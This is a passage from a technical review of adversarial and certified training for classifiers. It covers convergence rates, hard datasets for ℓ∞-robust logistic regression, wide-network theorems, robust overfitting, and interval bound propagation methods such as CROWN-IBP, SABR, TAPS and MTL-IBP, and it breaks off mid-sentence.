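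The slow rate does little harm here. Both worst margins are positive after the first round, so the classifier is robust on both examples from then on. With weights of length 1, an error of 0.19 in the direction lowers the worst margin only from 0.25 to about 0.245. For robustness on the training set, the loss matters more than the direction, since every training example is robust once the total robust loss is below ln 2. The time this takes depends on the constant in front of 1/t.

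### A hard dataset for every number of rounds

That constant can be very large. Feng and Paudice prove that for every radius c between 0 and 2 and every number of rounds T above 64/c, there is a robustly separable dataset on which, for any constant step size, the robust loss after T rounds is above a positive value that depends only on c. Their proof gives the value ln(1 + c/192).

The dataset is a single example with label +1. Let q = 4T². The first input value is 2, and the other q² = 16T⁴ values are each 1/q. For T = 100 and c = 1, the example has 1,600,000,001 values, and all but the first are 1/40,000, so its Euclidean length is only √5. The attacker can easily reverse the sign of the small values, so a robust classifier should ignore them. The best direction is (1, 0, …, 0), with γ = 2 − c = 1.

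Gradient descent does not ignore them. The table follows it with a step size of 1, starting from zero weights.

| Round | First weight | Each small weight | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0000125 | −19,998.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.99996 | about −1.6 billion |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0000625 | −99,994.5 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.9975 | about −1.6 billion |

In the first round, each small weight rises by a negligible amount, but 1.6 billion of them together add 20,000 to ‖w‖₁. The slope of the penalty is c for every positive weight, however small, so the second step lowers each small weight by almost 1, far past zero. The slope then changes sign, and the third step brings the weights back up to just above zero. The first weight gains only 1 per round, which cannot make up for the penalty on the others.

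A small step size reduces the oscillation but also slows the growth of the first weight. For T = 100 and c = 1, the proof implies that the robust loss after 100 rounds is at least 17 if η is about 0.007 or more. For any smaller η, the first weight and the worst margin both stay below 0.7, so the loss is at least 0.41, compared with 0.69 before training.

The general lower bound is much weaker, at 0.005 for c = 1. Both 0.41 and 0.005 are below ln 2, so for small step sizes the theorem shows that the loss has not vanished, but not that the classifier is still vulnerable.

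Feng and Paudice also show that if training continues indefinitely on this dataset, the loss tends to zero but rises infinitely often. They contrast this with ordinary logistic regression, for which Wu and colleagues showed that the loss eventually falls in every round for any constant step size, and that a step size proportional to T can reduce it to order 1/T².

### Why the two theorems agree

The convergence theorem applies to a fixed dataset as the number of rounds grows, whereas the lower bound uses a dataset constructed so that a given number of rounds, T, is too few. On the dataset for T = 100, the loss eventually falls as about 1/t, but not within the first 100 rounds. Extending the lower bound to 1,000 rounds would require a new dataset with 16 trillion input values.

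The classical bound for convex functions is also consistent with this. The regret argument from the section on robust optimisation, applied to w, shows that with a suitable step size, the lowest loss in the first T rounds exceeds the loss of any fixed classifier of length B by at most BG/√T, where G is an upper bound on the length of the gradient. For a single data point x, Feng and Paudice bound this length by ‖x‖₂ + c√d, because the slope of the penalty is up to c in each of the d coordinates. In the example with 1.6 billion values, G is about 40,000.

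The classifier (4.6, 0, …, 0) has a robust loss of 0.01. After 100 rounds, the classical bound guarantees only that gradient descent comes within about 18,400 of this loss. A guarantee of coming within 0.1 requires 3.4 trillion rounds. If G were √5, the length of the unperturbed example, 10,600 rounds would be enough. The perceptron bound grows with the dimension for the same reason, since the perturbed example can be about 40,000 long.

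The lower bound therefore rules out a dimension-free rate for gradient descent with a constant step size. The hard examples all have length √5 and robust maximum margin 2 − c, whatever T is, so no bound that depends only on the length, the margin, the radius and the number of rounds can guarantee that the loss goes to zero. Such a bound does exist for the ℓ2 ball, where Li and colleagues' bound on the loss does not contain d. The gradient of ‖w‖₂ has length 1 in any number of dimensions, while the gradient of ‖w‖₁ can have length √d.

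The effect may be mild for image-sized problems. The theorem requires T to be at least 33, so the smallest dataset it covers has 19 million input values. At the usual radius of 8/255 on 3,072 values, c√d is 1.74, while a uniform mid-grey image has length 27.7, so the attack adds little to the bound on the gradient.

The theorem also does not cover step sizes that change during training or methods other than plain gradient descent. On the example with 1.6 billion values, a method that updates only the weight with the largest gradient would never change the small weights. With a step size of 1, this method would reduce the robust loss to about 0.01 in 100 rounds.

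One could also average the weights over all rounds. Charles and colleagues' ℓ2 guarantee for training on one random example at a time applies to such an average. Averaging would not fix the run in the table, because the small weights alternate between almost 0 and almost −1. Their average is about −0.5, which still makes the worst margin hugely negative. Whether averaging helps at other step sizes remains open.

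### Faster methods and exact predictions

The logarithmic rates arise because the steps shrink along with the loss. Normalised gradient descent divides each step by the current loss, so the weights grow steadily instead of logarithmically. According to the summary in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), the margin then approaches its maximum at rate 1/t in ordinary training of linear classifiers, and a method that also rescales the weights as training progresses achieves an exponential rate. For robust margins, Feng and Paudice cite faster methods by Wang, Hu and colleagues, whose analysis does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks.

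These results are all bounds that hold for every separable dataset. For random data, one can predict the whole course of training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, assumes that the inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians and that each round uses one new example with its exact worst ℓ2 perturbation. As the input dimension grows, the robust loss concentrates around a curve that one can compute in advance from a system of differential equations.

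Sabelli applies this to least-squares regression, where the worst-case squared error on an example is (|w·x − y| + c‖w‖₂)². Even if w fits every example perfectly, the term c‖w‖₂ remains, so updates on single examples still change the weights. For inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees that training always moves closer to the best solution, whereas such step sizes exist for ordinary least squares without label noise. If adversarial training converges, it reaches the solution of an ordinary regression with a penalty on ‖w‖₂².

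### A small network under ordinary training

Logarithmic rates also occur in a network that is not linear. Smorodinsky and colleagues study ordinary training, without attacks, of a network with two ReLU units:

$$\Phi(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2)$$

The training set has two inputs, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The robustness margin is the smallest distance an attacker must move either input to change its predicted label. Its maximum is 1, reached when the decision boundary is at 0. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the gap between the margin and this maximum shrinks at the rate 1/ln t, with upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors. The result holds for step sizes up to 0.5 and almost all starting weights that classify both inputs with a loss below 0.5.

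The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary,

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

Each unit ends up responding to only one of the two inputs. From then on, w₁ and b₁ change by the same amount, and w₂ and b₂ by opposite amounts. As a result, the numerator tends to a constant that the starting weights determine, while the denominator grows only like ln t. Suppose w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.2 at the start, with both biases zero and a step size of 0.1. The boundary starts at the ideal point, 0, but training first moves it to about 0.21. It then drifts back, reaching about 0.10 after 10⁶ rounds and 0.05 after 10¹².

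In a simulation with 10,000 random starts, 2,368 runs learned to classify both inputs. In about 10% of these runs, both in theory and in the simulation, the numerator converges to a value of at least 1 in magnitude. Such a run would need more than 10⁴⁰ rounds to bring the margin within 0.01 of the optimum.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and consider it highly improbable that larger networks would converge faster, but their proof covers only this network and two training points. The slow rate also matters less at smaller attack radii. In the worked example, the margin never falls below about 0.79, so the network resists every attack of radius 0.75 throughout training. Long training is needed only to resist attacks with a radius of nearly the full distance of 1.

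## Very wide networks, and the gap between training and test data

The convergence results for linear classifiers rely on a robust loss that is convex in the weights. A neural network's loss is not convex, but it is nearly convex if the network is very wide and its weights stay close to their random starting values. The regret argument from the section on robust optimisation then applies. It bounds the loss only on the training examples, and robust networks often do far worse on new data.

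### Why a very wide network is almost linear

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units:

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$$

Here w_r holds the incoming weights of unit r, W collects all of them, and σ is a smooth activation function. The output weights a_r are 1 or −1 and stay fixed during training. Let the input x have length 1.

Suppose training moves every w_r by R/√m, so that W moves a Euclidean distance of R. If the slope of σ is about 1 and all the moves push the output in the same direction, the output changes by about R. The network's deviation from a linear function of the weights is much smaller. If σ has a curvature of at most 1, each unit differs from its linear approximation by at most R²/(2m), and the whole network by at most R²/(2√m). For R = 10, this bound is 0.5 with 10,000 units and 0.05 with a million. Theorists call the regime where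 the output can change a lot although each unit hardly moves the neural tangent kernel regime.

Since the usual losses are convex in the network's output, the loss at any fixed input is almost convex in W. But the loss is no closer to being concave in the perturbation, so the worst perturbation is as hard to find as before.

### Two different losses in one inequality

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) lets the training attack A be any procedure that returns a point in the perturbation set. L_A(W) is the average training loss at the points the attack finds against W, and L_*(W) is the true worst-case training loss. As in the section on robust optimisation, γ is the accuracy.

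In round t, the attack perturbs the training inputs to harm the current weights W_t. Keep these perturbed inputs fixed, and let ℓ_t(W) be the loss of any other weights W on them. Each ℓ_t is almost convex, so gradient descent has low regret. With enough width and enough rounds, every W* near the starting weights satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_t)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W^*)+\gamma$$

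On the left, ℓ_t(W_t) is the attack loss L_A(W_t). On the right, the perturbations were aimed at W_t, so they cannot harm W* more than its own worst perturbations would, and ℓ_t(W*) is at most L_*(W*). Therefore

$$\min_{t}\,L_A(W_t)\le\min_{W^*\text{ near the start}}L_*(W^*)+\gamma$$

The theorem bounds the trained network's loss under the attack used in training, which can be lower than its true worst-case loss. The true worst-case loss appears only on the right side of the inequality, for the comparison network. If the attack always finds a worst perturbation, the two losses are equal and the theorem bounds the robust training loss. If the attack returns every input unchanged, the theorem still holds but describes ordinary training. Gao and colleagues list this dependence on the training attack among their limitations, although they conclude in their abstract that adversarial training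 "finds a robust classifier". The bound also applies only to the best training round, which may not be the last.

The theorem for deep ReLU networks requires projecting the weights back towards their starting values after every step, which practitioners don't do. The network above doesn't need this projection. While the attack loss exceeds the comparison loss by more than γ, each step brings W_t closer to W*, apart from small errors. The weights therefore stay in the almost linear region at least until some round has reached the target.

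### A robust network near the start

The inequality is useful only if some network near the initial weights has a low worst-case loss, which requires a separate proof. Gao and colleagues first assume that the functions available to an infinitely wide network near its initial weights include one that fits every perturbed version of every training example. They then prove this for squared ReLU units, but the required width grows like (1/γ)^(d+1), where d is the number of input values. For d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the width is 10³⁰⁷³ units, ignoring constants.

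Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, avoid this exponential growth with the dimension by assuming that the training examples are well separated. All inputs have length 1, any two are at least a distance b apart, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of ε. The separation is s = b(b − 2ε), which is about 1 for b = 1.05 and ε = 0.05. A robust function for N examples with labels y_i is then

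$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x)$$

where q is a polynomial. With these values of b and ε, the product x_i·x is at least 0.998 when x is a perturbed version of x_i, and at most 0.5 when x is a perturbed version of another example. If q is close to 1 in the first range and close to 0 in the second, f* returns approximately the right label throughout every perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable q exists with a degree of at most (24/s)·ln(48N/γ), and that a wide ReLU network near its start can imitate f*.

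ReLU units complicate the argument because their slope jumps when they switch on or off. Earlier analyses of ordinary training needed the network to be almost linear only at fixed inputs. An attacker can choose the input, so Zhang and colleagues prove that the network is almost linear at all allowed inputs at once. The deviation from linearity is of order R²/m^(1/6), where R now sets how far each unit's weights may move. For R = 10, reducing the deviation to 0.1 takes about 10¹⁸ units, ignoring constants.

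The table compares the requirements, without constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of trained layers.

| Theorem | Bound on the attack loss | Width | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep ReLU network | Best nearby worst-case loss + γ | R⁹H¹⁶/γ⁷, and at least d² | R²H²/γ² |
| Gao and colleagues, one smooth hidden layer | Best nearby worst-case loss + γ | R⁴/γ² | R²/γ² |
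| Gao and colleagues, one layer of squared ReLUs | γ | (1/γ)^(d+1) | (1/γ)^((d+3)/2) |
| Zhang and colleagues, one layer of ReLUs | γ | Polynomial in d and (N/γ)^(1/s) | R²/γ², with R polynomial in (N/γ)^(1/s) |

For R = 10, H = 3 and γ = 0.1, the deep theorem requires a feasible 90,000 rounds but about 4×10²³ units per layer. Wide ResNet-28-10, which researchers often use for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, has at most 640 channels per layer. No layer has more than about 164,000 units, even if every image position in a channel counts as a separate unit.

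Zhang and colleagues' width is polynomial but no more practical. One term in it is N⁸, or about 4×10³⁷ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Another is (R²/γ)²⁴, where R depends on the size of q's coefficients. With s = 1 and γ = 0.1, the degree of q can be about 400, and the proof's bounds on the coefficients imply a width with more than 20,000 digits. This is larger than the 10³⁰⁷³ above, although both figures leave out constants. The result shows that the required width need not grow exponentially with the number of input values, but it does not explain why training works on networks of ordinary size. The exponent 1/s also makes the required width rise steeply when examples lie close together. If b is 0.5 instead of 1.05, s falls to 0.2 and (N/γ)^(1/s) rises from 5×10⁵ to about 3×10²⁸.

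*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent bound that needs no minimum width, for adversarial training on data where some classes are much rarer than others. It bounds the robust loss of the final model by the sum of two terms. The first is the average loss of each updated model on the attacks against its predecessor. The second measures how far the attacked inputs move between successive rounds, with more weight on later moves. The bound assumes that each attack finds the exact worst perturbation, and it does not show that the moves shrink. If they stay the same size, the second term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so more training weakens the guarantee.

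### Fitting arbitrary labels

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 theorem does not require the labels to be related to the inputs. It would guarantee a low attack loss on the training set even if each image's label were chosen by a coin toss, but no classifier could predict the coin tosses for new images. The theorem therefore implies nothing about test data without a further assumption. Montasser and colleagues' bound for CycleRobust does cover new inputs, but it requires a perfect attack oracle and a hypothesis class with finite Littlestone dimension.

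Gao and colleagues show that if a class of classifiers can robustly fit any N examples of d values each, with any labels, whenever their perturbation balls do not overlap, its VC dimension must be at least about Nd/2. The proof places d points so close together that, for any labelling of them, one ball can cover the positive points and a second, disjoint ball can cover the negative ones. Each pair of balls therefore accounts for d points that the class can label in every way. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, the minimum is about 77 million. Without robustness, a class with VC dimension of order N ln N is enough. A network that fits one particular dataset may not need this much flexibility, but classical bounds based on the VC dimension become uninformative when it exceeds the number of examples.

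### Robust overfitting

In practice the gap is large. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network against PGD on CIFAR-10. Under attack, its accuracy was almost perfect on the training set but only 47% on test images. Test accuracy without an attack was about 87%, so the failure was mainly in robustness. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images.

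Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this gap widens if training continues. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. Test accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training set kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

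| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Best test accuracy under attack | Final test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best epoch. In a separate run with a smaller network, they used 1,000 held-out training images to choose when to stop. Accuracy under attack was then 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set.

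Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, which balances clean and robust errors, reportedly reached 56.6% accuracy under attack, well above the usual results for PGD training. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES and ran training to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and type of attack as the original TRADES result.

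In experiments, wider networks reached a higher peak test accuracy under attack, but at every width accuracy fell from its peak with longer training, so width did not cause the decline. A theorem that guarantees a lower attack loss on the training set after more rounds is therefore little help in deciding when to stop.

### How many examples robustness needs

One explanation for the gap is that robustness needs more data than ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model with two classes, y = ±1. Each input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry, where θ is an unknown vector whose d entries have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). A single labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification, because the linear classifier with weights yx is very likely to misclassify at most 1%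 of new inputs. Robustness to an ℓ∞ attack of constant radius ε ≤ ¼ requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = ¼. The weights from a single example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels on ordinary inputs, where the average margin is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The attacker can exploit every weight, including the wrong ones, and lowers the margin by about 10,200, which makes the classifier no better than guessing. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the remaining 4,600 is more than three standard deviations above zero.

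No learner can avoid the need for more data. If the entries of θ are random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, a learner's best estimate of each entry after a small number n of examples has a typical size of √n/σ. If all these estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimated class centre from every input. The altered inputs then look the same for both classes to anyone who has seen only those n examples. The attacker can do this without knowing which classifier the learner chose.

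The model shows that robustness can need more data, but it does not predict how much more data images require. At ε = ¼ and d = 3,072, ε²√d is only about 3.5. The amount needed also depends on the data and the type of classifier. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, input values are only 1 and −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each value to 1 or −1 first removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is still enough. On MNIST, where pixels are mostly black or white, adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness.

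Rice and colleagues' comparison of remedies on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the gap coming from a shortage of data. When training ran to the end, penalizing the weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping. Combined with early stopping, none of them gained more than about half a percentage point. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier to training with early stopping raised accuracy under attack from 53.1% to 59.8%.

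The training procedure matters too. In Pan's 2026 comparison, averaging the weights during PGD training improved on early stopping alone without any extra data.

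## How certified training works

The convergence theorems for wide networks bound only the loss under the training attack. Certified training instead lowers the verified loss, an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The simplest way to compute the verified loss is interval bound propagation (IBP), and most later methods still use IBP for part of their training loss.

### Interval bound propagation

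Interval bound propagation (IBP) works layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds for every unit in the network that hold for every allowed perturbation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training on these simple bounds could produce more provable robustness than training on the more elaborate bounds of the time.

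For an ℓ∞ ball, each input value lies in an interval of radius ε around its original value. To pass such intervals through a linear layer with weights W and biases b, collect their centres in a vector μ and their radii in a vector r. The output intervals then have the centres and radii

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, which appear for the same reason as in the worst-case formula for a linear classifier. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Alternating these two rules takes the intervals to the last layer.

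The margin between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the linear rule can bound it directly. This gives a tighter bound than subtracting the upper limit of the wrong label's score from the lower limit of the correct label's score. Suppose the correct label's score is h, the wrong label's score is h − 0.5, and h lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the separate limits gives a lower bound of 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, although the margin is always 0.5.

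Let v_j be the resulting lower bound on the margin over the wrong label j. The input has a certificate if every v_j is positive, and the verified loss is

$$L_{\text{ver}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j}e^{-v_j}\Big)$$

With two wrong labels and margin bounds of 1 and −0.3, the loss is 1.00. This loss could exceed the true worst-case loss even if the margins were exact, because the perturbation that is worst for one wrong label may be harmless for another.

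The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. An earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues took 2 minutes.

### Two units with the same input

IBP treats the units of a layer separately, which can make its bounds very loose. For example, a network that computes relu(x) − relu(x), where relu(x) is max(0, x), always outputs 0. If x is between 0.5 and 1.5, each hidden unit has an interval with centre 1 and radius 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so its interval has centre 1 − 1 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and runs from −1 to 1.

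An output of −1 would require the first unit to be at 0.5 while the second is at 1.5. This is impossible because both units share an input, but giving each unit its own interval discards that information.

Training can tighten IBP's bounds. Let the margin of the correct label be 0.8 + a₁·relu(x) − a₂·relu(x), with a₁ = a₂ = 1 at the start. The true margin is then 0.8 for every x, but the verified margin is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.2, so IBP cannot certify the input. The verified margin rises with a₁ at a rate of 0.5 and falls with a₂ at a rate of 1.5. One gradient step of size 0.2 on the verified loss changes the weights to about 1.055 and 0.835, which raises the verified margin to 0.07, enough to certify the input. Gowal and colleagues saw similar tightening during training in a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, whose interval bounds were very loose at first.

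A certificate depends only on the current weights, so it is valid at whatever step training stops. But nothing described so far guarantees how many inputs will get one. For example, IBP's bounds are correct even for an untrained network, but they will usually certify no inputs.

### Starting from a radius of zero

The bounds are loosest at the start of training. Consider a layer in which every unit has 512 inputs and each weight starts at 1/16 or −1/16, a common size for random starting weights in such a layer. Ordinary signals stay about the same size from layer to layer because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Interval radii add up without cancelling, so the layer multiplies them by 512/16 = 32. A ReLU then halves the radius of an interval centred on zero, so each layer makes the intervals about 16 times as wide, and five layers make them about a million times as wide.

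Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, report that training on IBP alone often diverges for this reason. Gowal and colleagues' solution was to start with a radius of zero, where the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and to raise the radius slowly to its target. They also mixed the two losses:

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{ver}}$$

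Here L_clean is the loss on the unperturbed input. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, to ½ in the experiments. A higher final κ favours clean accuracy over certified accuracy.

The target radius in training can exceed the radius of interest, since a certificate for a ball of radius 0.4 also covers the ball of radius 0.3 inside it. Gowal and colleagues found that training with a larger radius improved results on test images. According to Kaulen and colleagues, slowly increasing the radius to its target originally took hundreds of epochs. Shi and colleagues later shortened this process by choosing starting weights for which the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer.

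### When IBP certifies every training example

A theorem in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) directly connects IBP to the finite-time theory of the earlier sections. It applies to the one-hidden-layer network of the previous section, with m ReLU units whose incoming weights are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. The training set has N examples with two possible labels, and each example has d values between ε and 1. No perturbed version of one example may be a multiple of a perturbed version of another. Training lowers the verified loss by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

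If the radius is small enough and the network wide enough, IBP certifies every training example at some point during training, with probability at least 1 − p over the starting weights. The theorem involves no attack, so it does not depend on an attack's strength.

The finite time can be obtained by an argument that resembles the perceptron proof. Let L be the sum of the verified losses over the training set. For example i, with verified margin v_i, let q_i = 1/(1 + e^(v_i)) be the corresponding probability of the wrong label. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the gradients of the N verified margins at the start. It is close to zero if some of these gradients nearly cancel or duplicate each other. While the weights stay near their starting values, L falls at a rate of at least (λ₀/2)·Σq_i². An example without a certificate has v_i ≤ 0 and therefore q_i ≥ ½, so L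 falls at a rate of at least λ₀/8 as long as any example lacks a certificate. Since L cannot become negative, that can last for a total time of at most

$$\frac{8\,L(0)}{\lambda_0}$$

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that L falls exponentially. This rate cannot hold indefinitely, because training with the logistic loss slows as the loss shrinks, as it does for linear classifiers. The conclusion about certificates does not depend on the exponential rate.

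It does need the weights to stay near their starting values for long enough. Without constants, the proof requires

$$\epsilon\lesssim\frac{p^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}N^4},\qquad m\gtrsim\left(\frac{d^{1.5}N^4}{p^2\lambda_0^2-\epsilon\,d^{2.5}N^4}\right)^2$$

and a second limit on the radius that is usually weaker. (The printed theorem has N³ in the first condition and a plus sign in the second denominator, but neither agrees with the proof.)

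More width cannot compensate for a large radius here, although it solves the problem in most theorems about wide networks. The interval bounds add up over all m units, so at the start the average gap between the true margin and the verified margin is about 0.4·εd√m, where ε is the radius and d is the number of input values. For ε = 0.01, d = 784 and m = 10,000, this gap is 313, and quadrupling the width doubles it. In a wider network each unit's weights move more slowly, by a factor of 1/√m, but the higher initial loss makes training last longer, by a factor of √m. These effects cancel, so only a smaller radius keeps the weights near their starting values.

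The conditions are far from practical. With 100 examples of 784 values, λ₀ = 1 and p = 0.1, they allow a radius of about 6×10⁻¹⁸ and require about 5×10²⁸ units, ignoring constants. The guarantee also covers only training examples. It bounds continuous time instead of the number of rounds, because the theorem gives no limit on the step size for ordinary gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem about width. They trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 5s, keeping the radius fixed throughout training. At a radius of 0.04, the verified training error stayed far above zero even with 80,000 units. At larger radii, the networks did little better than chance, with errors close to 50%. Wang and colleagues did not test whether raising the radius slowly, as practitioners do, would have prevented these high errors.

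### Bounding from the output backwards

A tighter bound can preserve some of the information that IBP loses. CROWN, a verification method by Zhang and colleagues, works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with straight lines to express the margin as a linear function of the input. If a unit's interval is entirely positive, the ReLU passes its input through, so no approximation is needed. For relu(x) − relu(x) on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, CROWN therefore computes x − x = 0, which is exact.

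On the wider interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the ReLU bends at zero. A line above it is 0.75x + 0.375, and a line below it is x. Using the lower line for the first term and the upper line for the second gives

relu(x) − relu(x) ≥ x − (0.75x + 0.375) = 0.25x − 0.375 ≥ −0.5

This is not exact, but it is better than IBP's lower bound of −1.5.

Full CROWN repeats the backward calculation for every hidden layer, which is too slow for training large networks. In CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues use fast interval bounds for the hidden layers and run the backward calculation only from the output. This takes about as many times the computation of an ordinary pass as there are classes. The training loss has the same form as Gowal and colleagues', with weight κ on the clean loss, but its verified part uses the margin bound

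$$(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,v_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the verified part remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every β between 0 and 1. Training usually starts with β = 1, when the interval bounds are loosest, and lowers β to 0 as the radius grows. For small radii, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1.

A network trained on IBP can nevertheless be harder to certify with CROWN than with IBP. For one such network, tested on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues failed to certify 10.7% of the test images with IBP, compared with 65.3% with CROWN. The lines in the example show how this can happen. On the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, CROWN's lower line x falls to −0.5, while IBP gives the correct lower limit of 0, since a ReLU is never negative. Neither method is always tighter, so a verifier can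 run both and certify an image if either succeeds.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Several later methods lower the training loss by no longer requiring it to cover the whole ball. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack finds. The box has radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and the method moves its centre inwards if necessary to keep the whole box inside the ball. SABR is equivalent to ordinary IBP when τ = 1 and to adversarial training when τ = 0.

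In the example with x between 0.5 and 1.5, suppose the attack ends at 1.5 and τ = 0.2. The small box runs from 1.3 to 1.5, and the interval bound on relu(x) − relu(x) shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2. If the margin is 0.8 plus this difference, SABR trains on a margin of 0.6 instead of −0.2. Training then does much less to change weights that were causing no real vulnerability. Müller and colleagues reported that SABR achieved higher clean and certified accuracy than previous IBP-based methods.

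TAPS, a method by Mao and colleagues, splits the network into two parts instead. IBP propagates the full ball through the first part, producing a box of possible hidden values, and an attack then searches this box for the point that produces the highest loss when passed through the second part. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that the attack's underestimate is meant to offset some of IBP's overestimate. The attack may still choose a combination of hidden values that no input can produce, such as 0.5 and 1.5 in the two-unit example. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full ball.

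MTL-IBP simply mixes the attack loss and the verified loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}$$

In the toy network of the first section, the attack loss was 0.40, the true worst-case loss 0.60 and the verified loss 0.85. With α = 0.2, the mixture is 0.49, which is below the true worst case. The mixture is an upper bound only if α is at least 0.43, and calculating this threshold for a real network requires knowing the true worst-case loss.

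CC-IBP, a closely related method, mixes the attack's margin with the verified margin before computing the loss. In the toy network, these margins are 0.7 and −0.3, so α = 0.2 gives a mixed margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47.

| Method | Training loss | Control parameter | When the loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Clean loss mixed with verified loss | κ, the weight of the clean loss | κ = 0 |
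| CROWN-IBP | The same, with averaged margin bounds | κ, and β for the average | κ = 0, for any β |
| SABR | IBP loss on a small box around an attack | τ, the relative size of the box | τ = 1 |
| TAPS | Loss at an attack on a box of hidden values | The layer at which the network splits | Only if the attack finds the maximum in its box |
| MTL-IBP | Attack loss mixed with verified loss | α, the weight of the verified loss | α = 1 |

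The mixed losses still bound the verified loss, though more weakly, because none of their terms is negative. MTL-IBP's training loss is at least α times the verified loss, so the verified loss is at most the training loss divided by α. For α = 0.01, a training loss of 0.005 on an example implies a verified loss of at most 0.5, which certifies the example because it is below ln 2. A training loss of 0.05 implies only that the verified loss is at most 5. For IBP with κ = ½, the verified loss is at most twice the training loss.

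The final certificates remain valid even when the training loss is not an upper bound, because their proof does not use the loss. After training, a verifier uses the finished weights to bound the margin over the full ball. In the two-unit example, if SABR left the network unchanged, plain IBP would still fail to certify it, but the backward calculation would certify its margin of 0.8. Methods with such losses can produce networks that IBP cannot certify, so these networks need a stronger verifier after training. The share of certified examples also can no longer be read from the training loss.

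### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks usually have better clean accuracy and resist attacks better than networks from certified training, but their robustness is hard to prove. Two methods from 2026 try to combine the advantages of both by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, here an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

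Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the attack loss:

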